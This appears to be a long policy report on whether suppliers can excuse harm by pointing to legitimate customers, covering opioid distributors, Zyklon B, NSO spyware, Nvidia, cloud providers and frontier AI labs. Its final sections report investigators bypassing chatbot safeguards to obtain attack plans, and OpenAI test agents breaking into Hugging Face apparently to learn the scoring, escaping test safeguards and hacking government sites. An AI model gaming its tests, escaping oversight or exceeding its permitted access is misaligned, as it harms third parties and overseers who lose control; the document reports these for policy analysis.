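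The appeals court sent the case back for Faber to reconsider the evidence under the broader duty, without finding the distributors liable. *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that on January 30, 2026, the companies told the trial court that its existing factual findings still stood. Faber's finding that they had blocked every suspicious order they identified could help them. But a company that keeps raising its limits will identify fewer suspicious orders, and the appeals court told Faber to consider whether that happened here.

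*Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim* (Alexander, 2025) criticizes the ruling on the principle that federal judges should not expand a state's law without guidance from its highest court. West Virginia's highest court had declined to say whether distributing drugs could be a public nuisance, and Oklahoma's had rejected a similar claim under that state's statutes. The objection is to the kind of lawsuit the city and county brought. The duty to check each order comes from federal drug law and would remain if the nuisance claim failed.

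A Cencora spokesperson quoted by Legal Newsline complained of a different problem, that distributors walk a "tightrope" between providing necessary medicines and preventing diversion. Holding an order can indeed leave a patient in pain. But reporting an order to the DEA does not itself keep medicine from anyone, and it is hard to see how reporting 16 orders out of 775 helped patients more than reporting several hundred and investigating them quickly would have.

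### Bruno Tesch and the poison gas

Sellers find it harder to question official buyers than pharmacies, because the government that might otherwise restrain the buyer is doing the buying. Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm, Tesch & Stabenow, that distributed Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide. The German army and the SS bought the pesticide to kill lice and other vermin, but the SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz.

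In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn, for supplying the gas knowing that it would be used to kill Allied civilians held in concentration camps. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1947) summarizes the evidence. Neither side disputed that the gas had a lawful use or that official bodies had bought it. Tesch said he had known nothing of the killings and had sold the gas for pest control.

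The most damaging witness was Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper at the firm. He testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's account of a business trip. It described military officials discussing killing Jews with prussic acid, the active ingredient of Zyklon B. According to Sehm, Tesch had proposed using it in a sealed space, as one would against vermin. The court did not have the document, and Tesch denied it had ever existed.

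The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were hanged that May, and acquitted Drosihn. It gave no written reasons, but the judge advocate, the lawyer who advised it, had explained what the prosecution had to prove. The disputed point was whether the men knew that the gas was for killing people. The judge advocate also advised that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he had no power to influence or prevent the supply to Auschwitz. Weinbacher had that power because he ran the firm while Tesch traveled.

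The buyer's official standing did not help the two men. The War Crimes Commission concluded from the case that a civilian who assists a violation of the laws of war can also be a war criminal. If Sehm told the truth, the SS used the gas as Tesch knew it intended to, so he could not claim that he had expected an innocent use. The case is weaker authority against a seller who only ought to have known, because the charge was that the two men did know.

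### NSO Group and its government customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and read its messages. NSO says it sells only to government intelligence and law enforcement agencies it has vetted, and that they use the software against terrorists and serious criminals. Israel's defense ministry licenses the exports.

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 devices. The targets included journalists and human rights activists. NSO claimed immunity because it had acted for foreign governments. This is a stronger version of the legitimate-customer defense, since the seller claims the buyer's legal protection as well as its legitimacy. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim because NSO was a private company, not a foreign state or part of one. The Supreme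 Court declined to hear NSO's appeal.

NSO also maintained that its customers, not the company, operated the spyware. But according to WhatsApp's court filings, which drew on testimony from NSO employees, a customer only entered a phone number, and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps. The filings also revealed that NSO had cut off ten customers for abusing Pegasus. This was to its credit, but it also showed that the company could stop a government from using its product after the sale, which Thales says an arms maker cannot do.

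In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had violated federal and California hacking laws and broken WhatsApp's terms of service, leaving only the damages for a jury to decide. In May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensatory damages and $167,254,000 in punitive damages.

That October, Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to nine times the compensatory damages, or about $4 million. She thought there had been too few comparable smartphone surveillance cases to call NSO's conduct especially egregious. She also issued a permanent injunction forbidding NSO to target WhatsApp, although NSO had warned that this could put it out of business. NSO welcomed the lower damages, said the injunction did not bind its customers, and appealed.

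The injunction may cost NSO more than the damages, but the judgment is narrow. WhatsApp won because NSO had broken into WhatsApp's own systems, so Hamilton did not have to decide whether NSO was responsible for what governments did with the messages they collected. The activists whose phones were infected received none of the money. The official status of NSO's customers could not excuse a break-in that NSO had carried out itself. A spyware company that handed over its software and took no part in the hacking would be harder to hold responsible.

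### What defeated the defense and what sustained it

These courts applied different laws, on matters from conspiracy to war crimes, so a fact that decided one case might count for less in another.

| Factor | Counted against the seller | Counted in the seller's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Type of goods | Morphine had a small, restricted lawful market (*Direct Sales*) | Anyone could buy sugar, yeast and cans (*Falcone*) |
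| Size of orders | Tate bought about 180 times a normal practice's needs (*Direct Sales*) | Evidence of sales to known distillers was too vague (*Falcone*) |
| Knowledge | The court evidently accepted that Tesch and Weinbacher knew the gas was for killing people | Nobody proved that the dealers knew of the conspiracy (*Falcone*) |
| Response to warnings | Staff shipped orders despite their own doubts (*Masters*) | The distributors blocked the suspicious orders they identified (*Huntington* trial finding, now in dispute) |
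| Promotion | The company pushed bulk morphine with discounts (*Direct Sales*) | The platforms gave ISIS no special treatment (*Taamneh*) |
| Duty to monitor | Drug law required checks on each order (*Masters*, *Huntington* appeal) | The plaintiffs could identify no duty to cut off users (*Taamneh*) |
| Control | NSO's own system delivered the spyware | Drosihn had no power over the supply of gas |

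## How do Nvidia and the cloud companies answer for their customers?

Nvidia gives up possession of its chips when it sells them, as an arms maker does with ammunition. The cloud companies rent out machines that stay in their own data centers, so they can stop serving a customer without recovering any hardware. Both have rules about who may buy and what buyers may do, but the rules are better at keeping out excluded customers than at supervising approved ones. Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military in 2025, but only after a newspaper investigation.

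### What Nvidia promises

In May 2024, Nvidia described its products as general-purpose platforms and said that customers must obey American law, including export controls and their limits on end use. It also promised "appropriate action" if it discovered a customer violating its terms of use. Requiring customers to obey the law is close to premise 1 of the legitimate-customer defense. By promising to act, Nvidia accepted some duty after the sale, but only once it has discovered a violation, and it did not explain how it would discover one.

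Nvidia's *Human Rights Policy* (2022) is more demanding. The company endorses the UN Guiding Principles and expects customers to respect human rights when they use its products. It reserves the right to decline any business that may expose other people to an unacceptable risk of harm, which could include legal sales. If Nvidia learns of a concern that a business partner is using its products in connection with human rights abuses, it undertakes to restrict or end business with that partner until it has "high confidence" that this is not happening.

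Nvidia says it will act on a concern before anyone has proved abuse. None of the eight arms firms that answered Amnesty promised as much. But Nvidia admits that it cannot vet every future use of a programmable chip or "monitor uses of NVIDIA GPUs in the field". It therefore relies largely on other people to report abuses, and it runs a hotline that anyone can use anonymously.

That concession is reasonable for a chip that a distributor sells for use in an office server. It is much less convincing for the largest buyers. They announce their data centers and publish the models they train there, so Nvidia can know what a frontier lab is using its chips for without monitoring them.

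Nvidia updated the policy during its 2026 fiscal year, after an assessment of its human rights risks. The assessment identified five main areas of risk, including "responsible product use", according to Nvidia's fiscal 2026 sustainability report. The report covers suppliers in detail. Nvidia reviewed audits of 45 percent of its strategic suppliers that year, which brought the two-year total to 93 percent, and it worked with suppliers to correct problems with working hours, wages and hiring fees. The section on "Product Due Diligence" is three short paragraphs about responsible design and tools that customers can use to make their own products safer. It doesn't include how many customers Nvidia reviewed, warned or refused. BAE Systems' human rights statement also has more detail about suppliers than about customers.

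An outside review came to a similar result. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) lists large companies' public commitments. Nvidia's entry under heightened due diligence in conflict zones refers only to the company's policy on minerals. The index can miss what a company does privately, so Nvidia may be more careful about customers in war zones than the entry suggests.

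*Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, by Simkin, Pope and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), also lists hazards of frontier models, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and large-scale manipulation. They score each hazard from 1 to 64, multiplying its likelihood by its severity and by how hard it is to detect and predict. A frontier model belongs to the highest of their five risk classes, so an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, would have to approve it. They apply this procedure to Nvidia's own models, and they note that Nvidia was not developing any frontier models. Some of its customers were, so the assessment describes the dangers of one of the main uses of Nvidia's chips.

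### Checking who the buyer is

According to the 2022 policy, Nvidia checks every customer against US agencies' restrictions before a sale. It requires customers, resellers and distributors to follow export control law. If it knows too little about a prospective buyer, it has a third party research the buyer so that Nvidia "does not make any prohibited sale".

These checks are designed to prevent diversion. They screen for buyers whom the government has excluded and for middlemen who might pass chips on to them. A company can pass without showing how it tests its models or what it would do if one turned out to be dangerous.

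The best-known dispute over Nvidia's sales has also been about who the customers are. Anthropic has pressed for tight limits on chip exports to China, and in April 2025 it cited smugglers who had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy belly and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as tall tales and said American companies should concentrate on innovation. The US government later moved to allow sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared that decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

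Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the United States is better off if Chinese developers build on American hardware. He and Amodei disagree about premise 1, that is, about whether Chinese companies are acceptable customers, but their dispute leaves open what an acceptable customer may do with the chips. Amodei's comparison to nuclear weapons also raises the question of what his own company, Anthropic, does with the Nvidia chips it uses. Nuclear weapons are more alarming in some hands than in others, but anyone who sold them to a trusted buyer would still ask what the buyer was doing with them.

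### What the cloud companies forbid

Cloud companies add rules about use. Microsoft's terms require customers to keep AI under human oversight and to control who has access to it. According to Microsoft (2025), the terms also prohibit using its cloud or AI in any way that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people in ways the law forbids. Microsoft says the terms also rule out mass surveillance of civilians.

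The standard terms of Amazon, Google and Oracle also prohibit illegal uses and violations of other people's rights. Amazon adds a ban on encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm, and Oracle forbids using its services to injure people or damage property.

Microsoft's ban on harm is the broadest of these terms, but the company cannot apply it quite literally, because it has military customers in the United States and Israel, and armies exist partly to inflict harm. Someone at Microsoft has to decide which harms count, and the wording gives little guidance. The terms are clearest where they ban what is already illegal, so most of them are unlikely to affect a customer that obeys the law.

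### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can enforce its terms only if it has some idea of what its customers are doing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) gave an early, detailed account of how much it can find out. At a minimum, a provider has billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. They argue that it could probably learn to use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and to measure how much computing the job has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot see what the model is learning from or check whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

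If a lab rented 50,000 chips for four months, the provider could work out that the lab was training a very large model, and roughly how large the effort was. But the provider could not tell whether the lab had checked the model for dangerous knowledge of biology before releasing it, unless the lab chose to share the results. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers may eventually offer "confidential computing", which would let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

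Customers have good reasons to want a provider that cannot read their files. A hospital, for example, could hardly store patient records with one that read them. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, therefore proposes that providers mostly use the information they already have. They would keep records of large computing jobs, verify what customers report about them, and in some cases cut off customers that break the rules. The paper compares providers to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments.

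An executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 directed cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when foreigners trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping to domestic customers who used enough compute to train a frontier model, which would have included the leading American labs. American policy never went that far, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

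Heim and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. A customer might disguise a training run as something else or move to a country with looser rules. Some AI developers also own their data centers or partner closely with the companies that do, which could leave a provider checking on itself. Heim and colleagues say a developer should not be able to escape the rules by labeling its computing as internal.

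### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft supplies Israel's defense ministry with software, cloud services and AI tools such as translation. By early 2025, employees and journalists were asking whether the Israeli military was using these products to harm civilians in Gaza. Microsoft investigated internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that the reviewers had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

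Microsoft said its review was limited because it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds. It also disclosed that in the weeks after the October 7 attacks it had given the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others. Microsoft was therefore willing to judge a government's requests one at a time, a task that Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems said belonged to governments.

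On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final account from June 2026, says that nobody opened the files of Israel's defense ministry, out of respect for customer privacy. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business data, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report.

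Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had stopped providing a set of services to a unit of the ministry. He said that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and that like every company "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". Rolls-Royce had also argued from being a company rather than a government, but concluded that such decisions were not its to make.

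The customer was an official body of a recognized state and an American ally, and Microsoft did not wait for a court or government to tell it to stop. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was consistent with the terms, but did not demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. The case also weakens the excuse that a supplier would have to spy on its customers to discover misuse. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, nobody examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft still acted, although its investigation could not establish everything that had happened.

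Microsoft has not explained why its first review missed the problem. The blind spots it listed in May do not seem to be the reason, because the recordings were allegedly on Azure itself and the later evidence came from Microsoft's own records. The first reviewers may not have examined those records, or the employees they interviewed may not have known what the unit was storing.

Security clearances may also have contributed to the failure. Microsoft announced in June 2026 that it is reviewing how it oversees clearances in some countries outside the United States. It does not say that clearances caused the failure, but an employee whose clearance forbids discussing a customer's project would be difficult to interview about it. Microsoft is also improving its reviews of national security contracts before it signs them, and employees can now report concerns anonymously through a new portal.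 It also plans to review its policies periodically as circumstances change. Of these changes, the periodic reviews come closest to the continuing due diligence that the Guiding Principles require, although Microsoft gives no timetable for them.

The suspension covered only part of what the ministry bought. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that the Israeli military had at least 635 active Microsoft subscriptions. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another subscription, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek.

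The unit could also switch suppliers. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that it planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had written to Amazon and Google about how they were keeping their human rights promises. EFF reports that neither gave a substantive answer and that Amazon did not acknowledge the request. If the data did move, Microsoft ended its own contribution without ending the surveillance, just as the drug companies ended theirs without ending executions. But only a few cloud companies are large enough to store this much data, so a common rule among them could be much more effective than one company acting alone.

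### What shareholders have asked for

Investors had been questioning Microsoft's military business for years. In 2022, two shareholder proposals for independent reviews of its sales to US military agencies won 20 percent and 11 percent of the vote, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals on anti-climate investing, military tech and tax transparency*.

In 2025 the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an international Catholic women's organization, led a broader shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to assess whether its human rights due diligence worked. The proposal argued that "allegations of severe customer misuse" suggested it might not (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal*). The board recommended voting against the proposal. A month before the December meeting, Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025)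 told shareholders about the company's new reporting portal and stronger due diligence.

Of the two main firms that advise investors on such votes, Glass Lewis recommended voting against the proposal and Institutional Shareholder Services recommended voting for it, according to a release from the proposal's opponents on Business Wire. The opponents thought the proposal was discriminatory and meant to target Israel. The war in Gaza clearly prompted it, but a review of Microsoft's due diligence would cover other customers too. In 2026 the proposal's supporters also cited Microsoft's cloud services for American immigration enforcement and for a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs.

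The proposal failed with 26.34 percent of the vote, according to Microsoft's official count. A separate proposal also failed, with 27.48 percent. According to GeekWire, it asked for a report on data centers in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, and on the risk that governments there would use Microsoft's technology for surveillance or repression. Both proposals did better than the military proposals of 2022. Some supporters may have been worried about lawsuits or bad publicity, so the votes don't show how many investors thought Microsoft had done wrong.

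The Catholic group has filed its proposal again, and shareholders are due to vote on December 8, 2026. The group and 55 other shareholders hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million for the filers a year earlier. The board recommends rejecting this and three other shareholder proposals, according to the German investor article *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

The filers are not satisfied with the summary Microsoft published in June. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complain that it leaves out whether the military used the surveillance data to choose targets, offers no remedy to the people affected, and sets no deadlines. They also point out that employees had been raising the same risks since 2024, and that Microsoft fired four workers who took part in protests in 2025. They consider the firings retaliatory. If employees share that view, fewer will use the new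 portal, even though it is anonymous.

The 2026 proposal, published by the Catholic social justice group IPJC (2026), calls for a report on how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses "customer misuse" that violates human rights or the laws of war. That wording fits an army that breaks its contract better than a frontier lab, which may cause harm while using Microsoft's servers exactly as agreed. Even a thorough report on misuse could leave out such harm.

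### Suppliers that invest in their customers

A company with annual revenue of $331.8 billion could afford to cut off part of one ministry's services. The frontier labs are much more important to their suppliers. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted in 2024 that OpenAI was partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining the concentrated market for large-scale compute and the ties between AI developers and cloud companies.

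The suppliers also own parts of these customers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft put its stake at roughly 27 percent. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity. Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

A supplier that invests in its customer can learn things that an ordinary supplier cannot, because it can ask for information before it puts in more money. It can also make safety conditions part of the deal. But it has more to lose if it acts on what it learns. If Microsoft disabled OpenAI's servers because of a safety concern, it would lose a major customer's payments and reduce the value of its own shares in OpenAI. BAE Systems depends on Saudi orders, but it has no ownership stake in its customer.

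Nvidia also depends heavily on a few buyers. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of its revenue. Direct customers include companies that build servers for others, so it isn't clear from this figure which labs or cloud companies ended up with the chips. But Nvidia could investigate the buyers behind a large part of its sales by looking closely at a few accounts. The chemical supplier with 10,000 customers could not do that, which was its best argument for relying on permits.

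## Are frontier AI labs lawful, licensed and well governed?

As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are properly registered American companies that need no permit for their most dangerous work, and their leaders have asked for stricter rules. A supplier can easily establish the labs' legal status. The legitimate-customer defense also relies on their official permission and good character, which take longer to assess.

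### What the law requires

The laws written for frontier models mostly make developers assess risks, publish plans and report accidents. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them. If a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes it poses "systemic risk", and the developer has to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

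California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that rents servers on Anthropic's scale. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer whose model breaks into another company's network may not have to report it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

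A lab can satisfy a law like California's SB 53 with a modest plan, as long as it publishes the plan and keeps to it. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own use. He worries that any lab could write its risk reports to satisfy the rules without making its models safer. Confirming a lab's compliance would therefore be of some value to a supplier, but the supplier would still have to read the lab's documents to learn how it handles danger.

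### Investigations and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating the AI industry. Its targets include Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) cites Reuters as calling this the first official US enforcement action over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had got out of control. If Reuters is right, California had not yet used its new law against a lab over such an incident.

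On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also asked for marketing materials, and on October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had filed no case against either lab. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI in mid-October, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors and that the company violated consumer protection laws.

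Neither an investigation nor a lawsuit proves that a company broke the law. The FTC and the states are also relying on general consumer protection law, so a judge could find that a lab misled its customers without deciding whether it should have trained the model. A judge could also clear a lab of misleading anyone even if the training was reckless.

The investigation has already exposed one weakness, which is that regulators who depend on a company to report its own accidents learn of them only as quickly as the company chooses. President Trump's AI task force, which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps to lead, ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed such reports in some cases, according to an Ars Technica report cited by Infobae.

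### Nobody licenses the training

Neither American nor EU law requires a frontier lab to get approval for a training run. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk, but it can continue training without waiting for an answer.

American officials can still intervene in other ways. On June 12, 2026, the government cited national security in blocking Anthropic from releasing Mythos, then its most powerful model, to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on June 30, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Much like an export control, the order restricted who could use a finished model, and it involved no official judgment that Anthropic had been right to train Mythos.

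The nearest thing to official approval is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to ensure that the models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". They also agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check these controls, and an independent committee of directors oversee the whole process. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage accepting that it may make sense to make these steps law later.

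The accord could improve the labs' governance, especially if auditors report bad news directly to directors. But it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its auditor and may influence how it is tested. Trump's signature also does not make the accord a license, because no official considers a particular model under it, whereas an official who grants an export license has at least considered a particular sale and could have refused it.

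This matters for premise 3 of the legitimate-customer defense, which places the fault on the buyer or on the regulator that approved it. BAE Systems could point to the British government's approval, but a company that supplies a frontier lab can't do the same for the lab's decision to train a model, because no regulator approved that decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something close to a license. In an essay published on November 30, he asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a power to block models. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could stop a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors.

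*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't. Representative Greg Casar objected that slowing down was not enough. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Sacks may be right about the cost to small firms, but his objection is weaker for a rule that applies only to the few companies able to train the largest models. For now, Amodei's plan is evidence of what his company thinks is missing.

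### Who controls the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company mainly serve its shareholders, but those of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into its charter. In practice only shareholders, and not people harmed by a model, can sue to enforce that balance.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a second protection. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the company that builds the models. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. These arrangements are more unusual than those at BAE Systems or Raytheon, and they could let a board turn down profitable but dangerous work.

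OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be for a nonprofit board to use its power over a company. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The nonprofit now owns about a quarter of the company, so it has more money for its charitable work when the company does well.

Anthropic has faced a newer pressure since its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, less than two weeks before Amodei's essay. On the eve of the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in a statement complaining that Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape control, "yet races to build it first" (quoted in Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,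 a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, that September, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observed that his company was winning that competition. Neither criticism shows that Anthropic's directors have neglected their duty, but both show why a supplier should look at what a board has stopped as well as who appoints it.

### The pledge to pause

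Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development of more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. The new version, effective February 24, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful lab stops and several careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most powerful models, and the careful lab will have less influence over the rest of the industry. This is the arms sellers' inconsequence argument, and it has the same weakness, because a lab that keeps going can make its rivals go faster.

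Reviewers for a July 2026 report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Amodei has since argued for legislation on the grounds that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. A supplier could also conclude that a lab's policy is a reason to trust the lab only while the policy lasts, since the lab can rewrite it in less time than the supplier needs to build a data center.

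### What outsiders can see

Outside evaluators have seen much more of the labs than a supplier's credential check would show. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited record of their reasoning. METR (2026) also reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. After updating its review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

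In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to an employee's, with company hardware, office space and use of internal systems. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of how some models work, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and that it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

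Access during development matters because some dangers appear long before a model is ready for sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models could not have caught that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo is preparing to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its reasoning is sound.

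thezvi thinks that the labs have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. A METR study published on November 5 illustrates the problem. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the findings but acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable fear, but readers have to take more of METR's evidence on trust as a result.

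The study also shows that outside evaluators can be useful, since Anthropic let them publish an awkward finding while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace and the company was preparing to sell shares. No arms firm in Amnesty International's survey allowed anything comparable. But METR can only report on a training run, and Anthropic still decides whether to start it.

### The grades

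The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes a regular comparison of the labs' safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies using public data and the companies' own answers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses the American grading scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores:

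| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company earned an A in any of the six categories, and the report judged all nine to be failing on "existential safety", which covers their plans for AI as capable as humans or more so. The reviewers called efforts there "entirely inadequate", although they acknowledged some constructive attempts.

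The index rewards disclosure as well as safety, which probably lowered the grades of the four companies that did not answer the survey. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, said the framework did not suit its approach. The grades also depend on the reviewers' high standard for existential safety, which someone who doubts the danger would not apply. Even so, a supplier can use the ranking to compare customers, and others can ask a supplier that calls its customers well governed why it treats a company graded C+ the same as one graded F.

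In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to get help planning attacks from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Safeguards on all four resisted at first, but the investigators bypassed them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the platforms. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. Even so, the audit is good evidence that none of the four labs can keep determined people from misusing its product.

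### Models that reached outside systems

Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

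The attack was one of several lapses. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped testing safeguards within a few months and hacked government websites. The Associated Press more cautiously described the agents as probing government sites.

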